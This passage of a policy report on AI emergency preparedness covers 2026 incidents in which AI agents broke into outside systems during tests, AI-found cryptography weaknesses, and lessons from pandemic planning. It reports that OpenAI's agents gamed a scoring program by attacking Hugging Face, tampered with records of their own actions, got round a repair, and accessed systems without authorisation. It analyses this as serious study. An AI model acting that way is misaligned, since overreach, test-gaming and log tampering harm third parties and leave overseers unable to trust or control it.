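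More cases followed within a week. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. On 5 August Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organisation's systems. Irregular, the outside firm running Meta's test, had connected it to the internet by mistake. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed (quoted in The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). On 7 August US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive with concerns about the company's containment, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

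Google's case became public only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May, again in tests run by Irregular. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts. It found four cases, all in test environments that a single outside partner had built, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

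Several developers used the same supplier, Irregular, so one early warning could have reached all of them. If someone had spotted the April incidents at the time and told Irregular's other customers, Google might have checked its tests before May. Instead, the developers learned from one another's public statements, which appeared only because OpenAI and then Anthropic chose to publish them. No law required OpenAI to publish, because the incident fell far below the thresholds in the relevant state laws.

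### The Australian portal and American government websites

The longest delay with firm dates was in Australia. On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a government website with aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI told Services Australia, which administers Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the entry publicly on 24 September, 98 days after it happened.

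The agent had opened both public and non-public files, but the government did not believe it had reached any personal information, according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that Albanese ordered a forensic investigation and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late notice. Albanese also warned that other government systems might have been affected.

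Services Australia seems to have learned of the entry from OpenAI, not from its own monitoring. The complaint about late notice is fair, because 51 of the 84 days came after OpenAI had publicly admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By then, any government might have wanted to know whether its own systems were at risk. Searching the records of many test runs takes time, but a provisional warning would have let the agency check its own logs. The Australian government was responsible for the last two weeks of delay before the public heard, though it may have needed that time to establish what the agent had seen.

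On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used several US government websites in unexpected ways. At the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau they had read only public information, and OpenAI found no sign of a break-in. The same day Transluce, an outside research group that evaluates AI systems, published the first public report of a more serious case, in which agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

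### Pauses in training and a delayed release

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for the models it was preparing to release. By late August some work was slowly resuming under new controls, but the largest planned run was still on hold. On 26 September, a day after the disclosures about government websites, the company paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. Ortutay reports that the model had become much better at completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

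The warning about Astra led to action more directly than any other that summer, because the people who saw the problem worked for the company and spoke up before the launch. But delaying a release does little to prevent the kind of accident that had just happened at Hugging Face, where the model that did most of the damage was never going to be released and was used by only a small number of OpenAI's staff. A training pause addresses the risk closer to its source, provided that testing and internal use stop too.

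OpenAI lost money and research time to these measures, but its customers kept their access throughout, unlike the users of Fable 5 in June. The comparison reflects poorly on the authorities. They acted in June before anyone was hurt, but in July, when models did break into a company, OpenAI itself decided what to stop and for how long. Officials mostly got involved afterwards, for example when Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August.

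### Loss of control or a security lapse?

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers regarded the incident as the first real loss-of-control scenario. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, asked what people should expect of much stronger models if nobody could contain this one. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate about "loss-of-control incidents" and asked for binding federal standards.

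Other people blame how the companies set up their tests. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that such test environments are "notoriously insecure", and that one with a connection for downloading software was never sealed. Khlaaf used to audit systems such as those in nuclear power plants, where operators often cut the physical connection to the internet. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, also distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted, and thinks that taking many actions does not make an AI "rogue".

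By the strict definition, this was not loss of control. The agents operated for days without anyone at OpenAI knowing what they were doing, but nothing in either company's account suggests that the models themselves left OpenAI's computers. Once staff knew, they could end the runs, which was laborious but not extremely costly or impossible. The incident is a Deviation on Apollo's scale, since nobody has reported losses near $1.4 billion.

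The case may fit the looser definitions. The European one probably covers it, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its models. Under RAND's definition, oversight clearly failed, but it is debatable whether the consequences were potentially catastrophic. The agents gained write access to some of Hugging Face's code, and a great many companies use its software. No altered software reached those companies, but someone who counts near misses could reasonably call the consequences potentially catastrophic.

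The word "lapse" fits the Anthropic and Meta cases best. The tests presented every machine within reach as part of the exercise, but a wrong setting connected the models to real machines. The models did roughly what they were asked to do, but to the wrong target. The British case is different again, because the AI Security Institute gave the model internet access on purpose, but the model took actions nobody had authorised.

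At least some of the agents at OpenAI knew where they were. One described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others declined to take part. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and 700 of those agents joined the attack.

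The investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers by cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could make it accept those answers. They also tampered with records of their own actions. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not include the check they were trying to get past, so the effort gained them no points. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded similar shortcuts.

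The setup also mattered a great deal. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But a weaker model in the same badly guarded environment would not have escaped. Calling the incident only a security lapse would be misleading, because it leaves out the increase in capability that made an old weakness dangerous.

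The two readings lead to different preparations. If the problem is a lapse, the remedy is prevention through sealed test environments, requirements for outside testing firms, and audits to check both. If capable models will sometimes get out of even a well-built environment, someone also has to notice quickly, have the authority to stop the run, and be reachable by victims. An OpenAI employee told Booth that nobody can patch every route a creative AI might find, and the failed repair of early July supports that view. A government can act before this dispute is settled. Fast shutdown and a known contact at each developer are worth having under either reading, since Hugging Face would have needed both.

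The incident was probably also a capability event, at least for OpenAI's leaders, who had described the test environment as highly isolated. It may have surprised their staff less, since the same employee said related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

### What existed beforehand and what people improvised

Hugging Face was better prepared. Its monitoring worked, though slowly, and its security team could cut off access, replace credentials and rebuild servers without asking anyone. These are ordinary measures against human hackers, and they worked against AI agents too. The company had to improvise the analysis, which depended on a downloadable model it had not vetted for the purpose in advance. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users, which should make a refusal less likely next time.

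OpenAI had an on-call team, monitoring tools, a safety incident plan and a board committee on safety and security. It also reported the flaws to the maker of the faulty software, as is usual. But its plan had no settled procedure for agents that misbehave during a test. The company is only now writing down which behaviour requires escalation, who must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. It is also still building a tool, which would have been useful on 20 July, to halt every test of a given type at once.

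The two companies had made hardly any joint preparations. They matched their evidence because responders happened to find Hugging Face's credentials and called. Victims of an unidentified AI agent had no agreed way to ask every large developer whether the agent was theirs. If there had been one, Hugging Face could have sent out the name of the OpenAI server as soon as it was found, perhaps several days before the companies made the connection.

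OpenAI's most concrete new rule is that responders should pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also wants a circuit breaker that stops tests automatically if nobody answers. The alarm on 27 June was real and the staff knew where it came from, so under the new rule they should have paused the test two weeks before the break-in, provided the alert counted as severe. It apparently did not look severe to the people on call that day.

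## The AI discoveries in cryptography of November 2026

OpenAI and Hugging Face had to improvise much of their response in July. But experts, standards and a replacement technology were already in place later that year when AI models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. Two sets of findings became public within three days, and many people confused them. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on encryption designed to withstand future computers. On 2 December US officials warned of other discoveries, still unpublished, that affect encryption in use today.

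### A switch already under way

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key over a line that someone may be tapping. They do this with public-key cryptography, which uses calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, the best-known system, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its two prime factors, while elliptic-curve systems rely on a different problem. Both can also produce digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update comes from its maker.

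A large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Nobody has built one, but a spy can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once one exists. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore chose a replacement called Kyber in July 2022 (The Hacker News) and later standardized it as ML-KEM. ML-KEM sets up secret keys, and a companion standard, ML-DSA, produces signatures. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage among the products that already support or use ML-KEM. In June 2026 President Trump ordered that the most important federal systems adopt the new key methods by 2030 and the new signatures by 2031.

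Both standards rely on lattices (regular grids of points) in hundreds of dimensions. The sender hides a secret in the grid. Someone with the right key can find it easily, but nobody knows a practical way to find it without the key.

### The lattice papers

Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. One describes an attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The attack works on structured lattices, in which a pattern repeats through the grid. The standards use this pattern because it allows shorter keys and faster software, but attackers can also exploit it.

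The attack needs a large quantum computer. It is important because of how the number of steps it takes grows with *n*, the size of each structured block in the lattice. Cryptographers had believed that the best attack would take exponentially many steps, roughly 2^*n*. Anthropic's attack takes roughly *n*^(log *n*) steps if the number of blocks stays the same. With base-2 logarithms and constants ignored, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the first figure from 2^256 to 2^512, but the second only from 2^64 to 2^81. Making the blocks larger would therefore add much less security than expected.

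The constants are enormous, however. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the ML-KEM or ML-DSA standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. Older attacks need much less computation and are still far out of reach. Both standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, which greatly increases the computation the new attack needs.

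It is less certain how long that will remain true, and the panel expects someone to improve the attack soon. A few hours before the papers came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that structured lattice problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. According to Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, he later added that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computational overhead of the extra blocks. He also recalled in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that he had asked in 2022 why NIST did not accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, a question that looks better now. CIRG wants NIST to standardise more systems with different designs, even if they are less efficient.

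Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. But the strength of such evidence depends on how thorough the search was, so the panel asks AI companies to disclose what they tried and how hard they tried.

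NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Ryan, of the security firm Trail of Bits, advised users of ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while changing keys in a hurry was more dangerous than the attack.

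### Two weeks' notice

Security researchers follow a custom called coordinated disclosure: whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can deal with it before publishing. Anthropic had done this that summer, after its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a signature system that was a candidate for standardisation and had passed two rounds of expert review. Qtonic Quantum, a newsletter, reports that Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and that they withdrew the system 17 hours after publication in July.

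Anthropic shared the results of the lattice papers on 16 November with several of the cryptographers who later spoke as CIRG, giving them two weeks to review the work. It also told the US government before publication. CIRG released its assessment on the same day as the papers, so anyone running an affected system could read both together.

It is not entirely clear who convened the panel. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) describes it as the work of academic and industry cryptographers, but Steve Weis, who announced it, works at Anthropic. Weis said that it was independent and "not an Anthropic group". Its members serve in a personal capacity, and its website did not explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority. A company that helps to assemble its own reviewers deserves some suspicion. Here, though,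 the papers are public, so other experts can check the panel's work, and CIRG's advice to develop alternatives to structured lattices does not make anyone look good.

The secret lasted less than two weeks. By 28 November rumours were circulating of a fast way to factor large numbers, which would have broken RSA. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who knew about the papers, then posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and posting one lets someone prove later that they already knew the text, without revealing it at the time. Another user worked out the title by having AI models guess likely wordings until one matched the hash. Aaronson saw no reason for Anthropic to keep waiting once the rumours had started, since nobody was in immediate danger. He is probably right that publishing a few days earlier would have done little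 harm, although publishing before the panel had finished might have caused more alarm than the rumours did.

### The unpublished weaknesses

The National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office issued the warning of 2 December. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA still told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their switch to new encryption at once. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly urged everyone else to adopt it as soon as possible.

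Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave some more detail in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found the flaws while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they do not affect NIST's new standards. The companies reported the flaws promptly to the US government, but they are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries.

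The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, but Whitehouse stressed that such deadlines "aren't optional".

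Officials have not named the affected algorithms, and Whitehouse would not say whether an attack needs a quantum computer. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the internet uses, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The guidance tells operators to remove several methods that use these curves but allows larger versions of RSA as a stopgap. This suggests the curves are weak, but the NSA might have wanted those methods removed anyway, because they are not approved for national security systems. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, later reported hearing from a reliable source that one of these curves was broken. Cryptographers call a curve broken if any attack beats its expected security level, even if the attack is impractical.

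Naming an algorithm would tell attackers where to look, and a good AI model might then find the same flaw. But attackers can read the NSA's guidance as closely as Valsorda did. Meanwhile, a hospital with hundreds of systems does not know which to fix first. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that the silence is causing panic, and that a rushed switch will cost more and may take important systems offline. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST as its public voice. That seems better than the present arrangement, in which the best public information comes from people interpreting a spy agency's advice.

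### If someone else had found them first

A hostile group that discovered the lattice attack could not have used it, because nobody can build a computer large enough. The damage would have come later, as governments and companies kept investing in structured lattices without knowing about the problem while the group worked on improving its attack.

A weakness in today's encryption could be far worse, depending on the details that remain secret. If the attack were practical, the group could read recorded messages, and this could go undetected for years because decrypting a copy leaves no trace on the computers that sent the original. The group could also forge signatures and pass off malicious software as a genuine update. Someone might notice that, but investigators would probably suspect a stolen key before a flaw in the cryptography.

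Some of the internet would have been safe even without a warning. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Systems that use it often run an old method and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both. The events of that week showed that this was a sensible precaution. Signatures are less well protected. Ryan notes that few systems use ML-DSA yet, because engineers prioritized messages that a future quantum computer might decrypt. Nobody can forge a signature without a working attack, so replacing signatures could wait as long as the threat was years away. Valsorda now considers this work urgent too, since it can't wait if a practical attack already exists.

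### Preparations made for another threat

Most of this protection exists because people spent years preparing for quantum computers. It also worked against a threat from AI, so the new encryption is a good example of a no-regret measure. In December 2025 NIST (2025) had also published guidance on "crypto agility", the ability to replace an algorithm without interrupting the systems that use it. Institutions are unlikely to be this lucky often. If an AI model discovered how to make a virus more dangerous, for example, 70% of the population would not already be vaccinated against it.

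The preparations also had gaps. A NIST official told CyberScoop that the agency had made its recent progress "in spite of the loss" of staff. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else, yet they had not planned to finish moving their own systems for several years. They have since brought the date forward to the first half of 2027.

The unpublished discoveries were probably a capability event for the authorities, who had to revise their plans, although the attack on HAWK had given some warning. But both companies found the weaknesses by deliberately testing what their models could do in cryptography. The government learned of the weaknesses because the companies chose to report them, and a secret group could have run the same tests without telling anyone.

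The US government has since discouraged this kind of testing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on code-breaking at the NSA's request, according to Reuters reporting in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Anthropic has reportedly held back since October, which suggests that the NSA knew of at least some of the weaknesses a month or more before the public did. The agency is also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and the right to see important findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to make these decisions. But the joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

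A short pause is easy to justify while defenders replace a method known to be weak, but a permanent restriction would leave other weaknesses for someone else to find. Giving the NSA a right to see findings first also creates a conflict of interest, because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and may sometimes prefer that nobody fix a flaw.

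## Pandemic plans before COVID-19

Preparations for quantum computers happened to help against AI too. Britain and the United States were less fortunate in 2020, when they had prepared for an influenza pandemic but faced a coronavirus. Pandemic planning is still the most common model for AI emergencies. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, the policy researcher Akash Wasil recommends it because pandemics and AI both involve sudden and uncertain dangers. He points to the US pandemic office, which runs drills, clarifies responsibilities and advises the president directly. Whether his advice is good depends partly on how well the pandemic preparations worked.

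### The countries at the top of the index

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and general vulnerability. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average score was 40.2, and the index warned that no country was fully prepared.

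COVID-19 appeared about two months later. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared two sets of preparedness scores with how soon each country detected its first case and its deaths per million people by mid-2020. Neither set predicted either outcome well. The risk of importing cases from China predicted the timing of the first detected case much better, and the share of people over 65 predicted deaths better. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* also found that the index was a poor predictor in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Several other studies found more deaths in countries with higher scores.

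Countries that scored higher on the Global Health Security Index (GHSI), which rates preparedness for epidemics and pandemics, appeared to fare worse against COVID-19, but preparation is unlikely to have been the cause. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* attributes most of the result to other differences between countries. Those with high scores tend to have older populations, the virus reached them earlier, and official death counts are not comparable across countries.

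The result also depends on when the comparison is made. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) compared scores with deaths per head in the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, as one would expect if preparation helped. Vaccines had arrived by then, so the change may partly reflect countries' ability to buy and distribute them. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), some of whom had worked on the index, adjusted for age and uncounted deaths across most of the world and found that higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality, although the United States did much worse than its score implied.

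Comparing American states avoids some of these problems, since they share a federal government and similar ways of counting. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) tested two preparedness indices on all 50 states and Washington, DC, over three periods in 2020. In the first period, states with higher scores on either index reported more deaths. In the second, states with higher scores on one index had lower excess mortality. Boyce found no other significant link.

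The index therefore probably measured something real, but it was a poor guide to how countries would fare in the first months, when preparation should help most. Its defenders can fairly reply that it measured what countries were able to do, and that no index can predict whether leaders will use that ability. But that also means a high score should not have reassured anyone.

### Warnings from the exercises

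Both countries had also rehearsed a pandemic. In October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, health services, local emergency partnerships and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus. Over three days they acted out the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The official report concluded that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, social care and mortuaries could not expand enough. Officials also tended to rely on their memories of the mild swine flu of 2009 instead of consulting the plans.

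According to *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK COVID-19 Inquiry, the minutes of a ministerial meeting in February 2017 did not mention the main conclusion of Cygnus. The ministers did ask for work on more radical ways to slow transmission, on keeping non-essential workers at home and on pandemics with different characteristics, but officials left all three out of the work plan they drew up in April.

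A smaller British exercise had come closer to the 2020 pandemic. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated a MERS outbreak with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. MERS is a coronavirus disease that kills about a third of known patients. The participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before. They drew up 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea, a plan to expand testing and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It completed some of them in part, but nobody wrote the paper on South Korea.

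The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. In its scenario, tourists returning from China brought a new strain of influenza that made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. A draft report on the exercise, which The New York Times obtained in March 2020, described confusion over which agency was in charge, a lack of money, and shortages of protective equipment that American manufacturers could not quickly relieve. States ran into the same shortages that spring.

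The exercises succeeded in exposing these weaknesses. The United States had only months to fix them before COVID-19, but Britain had more than three years.

### The wrong pandemic

Hallett's best-known finding is that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She accepts that influenza was the biggest predictable threat from disease, but criticises officials for planning for almost nothing else. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and nobody had updated it. The strategy was based on the assumption that widespread infection was inevitable and dealt mainly with how to cope with the casualties, so Britain had no testing, tracing and isolation system that it could expand quickly. Hallett writes that if the government had been asked in 2019 what the country was prepared for, it could only have answered that it was prepared to carry out the 2011 strategy.

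Ministers abandoned the strategy almost as soon as COVID-19 arrived. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that it was "woefully inadequate". Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, testified that nobody had planned a lockdown, so there were no guidelines on when to start one or what it should achieve.

Saying that Britain prepared for "the wrong pandemic" understates the problem, if anything. Cygnus tested Britain's readiness for influenza, the disease it was supposed to be ready for, and the result was still "not sufficient".

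Hallett made ten recommendations. The UK government (2025) reported on them in July 2025:

| Recommendation | Position in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| One ministerial committee on emergencies, chaired by the leader or deputy leader | Closed. A senior Cabinet Office minister chairs it |
| Stop putting a single department in charge of each emergency that affects the whole country | Refused, but the Cabinet Office now shares the lead |
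| Assess a wider range of scenarios | Review of the method to begin in late 2025 |
| A single UK-wide emergency strategy | Several separate plans instead |
| Better data and research for emergencies | Under way |
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | First exercise planned for autumn 2025 |
| Publish findings within three months of an exercise | Up to 12 months for the largest ones |
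| Report to Parliament at least every three years | Closed. Ministers make a statement every year |
| Regular challenge from outside "red teams" | Trial planned for autumn 2025 |
| An independent statutory body | Refused in favour of expert panels |

The UK government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025) defines "closed" as fully implemented. That overstates what was done about the ministerial committee, because Hallett wanted the prime minister or deputy prime minister to chair it.

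The UK has made progress since. The Pegasus exercise in autumn 2025 used an enterovirus, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness*, so officials have now rehearsed for something other than influenza. In March 2026 the government replaced the 2011 strategy. The UK government (2026) promises plans for all five main routes by which a disease can spread, and about £1 billion for health protection. But the new strategy is not a plan for responding to a pandemic, and the government said the full Pegasus report was due in winter 2026, about a year after the exercise.

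In September 2026, Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK rated 36 recommendations from the Covid inquiry's first three reports. *Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* lists 11 as on track, 13 as having made moderate progress, 6 as having made little progress and 6 as rejected. Although they come from a campaign group, these ratings do not look harsh beside the government's own account.

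### South Korea after MERS

South Korea at first responded badly to its own warning, an outbreak of MERS in 2015. That May, a man who had caught the disease in the Middle East visited several hospitals before anyone recognised it. The outbreak infected 186 people, killed 38 and put about 17,000 into quarantine.

The government then changed the law to let regulators authorise a new diagnostic test within days in an emergency, without the usual full approval. It also gave investigators access to infected people's phone locations and card payments. Hallett describes how the country added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In December 2019, according to Reuters, its disease control agency rehearsed an outbreak of an unknown pneumonia in a family returning from China. The experts worked out how they would identify the cause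 and test for it.

The real outbreak came a month later. On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases, officials called company representatives to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station and asked them to develop tests. Officials authorised the first test on 4 February. South Korea and the United States had confirmed their first cases at almost the same time. Reuters reported that by mid-March South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people, while American laboratories had run about 60,000 tests for a population six times as large.

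Despite testing, South Korea had a large outbreak linked to a church in the city of Daegu, and recorded more than 900 new cases on one day at the end of February. But testing allowed officials to find infected people and isolate them along with their contacts. By mid-March, new cases had fallen to around 100 a day without a national lockdown.

Other things probably helped too, including public memories of MERS and a willingness to accept surveillance that many countries would find intrusive. But the tests are the clearest case of preparation helping, because one can trace them from the change in the law to the results in February. Britain's health department conceded in September 2020 that a fuller understanding of Asian countries' responses might have led it to start building testing systems earlier. After Exercise Alice, nobody wrote the paper that was supposed to provide that understanding.

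### Plans that mainly reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that some emergency plans are "fantasy documents". Organisations write them for disasters that nobody has experience of handling, such as a huge oil spill in Alaskan waters or a nuclear war. Since planners cannot draw on past successes, they claim that the new danger resembles one they understand. American civil defence officials, for example, could treat nuclear war as a very large natural disaster. Planners may sincerely believe in these plans, but the plans mainly persuade the public and regulators that someone is in control.

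Britain's influenza strategy fits this description fairly well. It helped give the country a reputation for being well prepared, and officials applied it to other diseases without asking whether it would work. Cygnus fits less well, because its report described the problems openly. But the government did not publish that report until October 2020, so before the pandemic the public mostly heard reassurance.

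One reply to Clarke is that planning can be useful even if the document is not, because people who have planned together know whom to call and what powers each of them has. South Korea's December rehearsal supports this, since the experts came away with a testing method they needed within weeks. Another objection is that fantasy documents are much easier to recognise after a disaster than before one. A realistic exercise helps with this, because a step is probably a fantasy if nobody can name the staff, equipment and legal powers it requires.

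People planning for AI emergencies have little experience to draw on, so they borrow from pandemics, reactor accidents and computer crime, which is the habit Clarke warned about. They therefore have good reason to check where each comparison fails, and to try out AI plans, as RAND has begun to do, before relying on them.

### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked whether to plan for particular dangers at all. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, predicting and preventing a specific danger, with resilience, the ability to cope with a danger once it has appeared. A society that spends heavily on dangers that never occur has less money, knowledge and spare capacity for the ones that do. Wildavsky still thought anticipation made sense when people understood the danger well and knew what would work against it.

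*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, similarly recommends "generalised resilience" over attempts to forecast separate risks. It notes that the British government had once projected 100 deaths from a new infectious disease. By June 2023, the official count of deaths involving COVID-19 was above 225,000. Hallett adds that Britain had too little resilience, since many people were already in poor health and public services were running at or beyond capacity in normal times.

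But coping with a danger after it appears works only if there is time to learn. If infections double every three days, a government that waits two weeks faces about 25 times as many (2^(14/3)). Some harms also leave no chance to recover, and loss of control in the strict sense could be one of them. "General resilience" is also a vague thing to ask a finance ministry to pay for, because someone still has to choose between beds, laboratories and backups, and that requires some idea of what might go wrong.

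South Korea's preparations suggest that anticipating a specific danger and building general resilience are less opposed than Wildavsky argued. The government acted because of MERS, but its emergency approval route and most of the laboratories can be used for any new infection. Crypto agility, the ability to replace encryption algorithms quickly, is similarly useful whichever algorithm fails. For AI, this favours tools that work in many situations, such as a fast way to halt a system or restore a network, over detailed plans for one imagined scenario.

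### How far the comparison with AI goes

The analogy works best for detection lag. South Korea found cases quickly because it had already built the means to do so, and AI developers likewise need monitoring in place before an incident. But the spread of a virus is much easier to measure than that of a runaway AI agent. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and laboratories everywhere could use it to make a test. Officials could then count cases and see whether their measures were working. No comparable test can show how many computers an agent has reached.

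Attribution matters more for AI than for pandemics. Scientists still disagree about where the COVID-19 virus came from, but hospitals could treat patients and governments could slow the spread without knowing. Hugging Face could also cut off its attackers without knowing whose they were, but only OpenAI could switch them off. Wasil adds that scientists understand AI threats less well than biological ones, and that AI threats are more varied, ranging from terrorists misusing a model to a system escaping control.

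The comparison is weakest on adaptation. Viruses change through random mutation and selection, which is how later variants of COVID-19 partly escaped immunity. An AI agent with internet access could read the emergency plan and adapt to it, and OpenAI's agents had already found a way around one repair. The Lords committee complained that Britain keeps its emergency plans too secret, and more openness before 2020 would probably have exposed the gaps. But the technical details of how to stop an AI system may have to stay where the system cannot find them. The government could still publish who is in charge and what powers they have.

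The two hazards also differ in who can stop them. Slowing a pandemic takes the cooperation of millions of people, whereas Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline by itself. Downloadable models are closer to a virus in this respect.

AI planners have most to learn from 2020 about the disruption caused by shutting things down. Britain could not test enough people to find out who was infectious, so it told almost everyone to stay at home, whereas South Korea could find infectious people and isolate them. The withdrawal of Fable 5 was far smaller in scale but closer to the British response, because Anthropic could not tell which users the order covered.

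## Three Mile Island, the Morris worm and the 2010 flash crash

South Korea built its testing system after an outbreak that killed 38 people. Several other standing response systems grew out of accidents that did limited harm. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to emergency plans around every American nuclear plant. The Morris worm, a runaway program released in 1988, led to the first computer emergency response team. The 2010 flash crash, a stock market plunge that lasted about half an hour, led to automatic pauses in the trading of individual stocks.

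### A reactor that shut down and still melted

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that carried water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down automatically in about one second, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*. The shutdown ended the chain reaction, but the core was still in danger.

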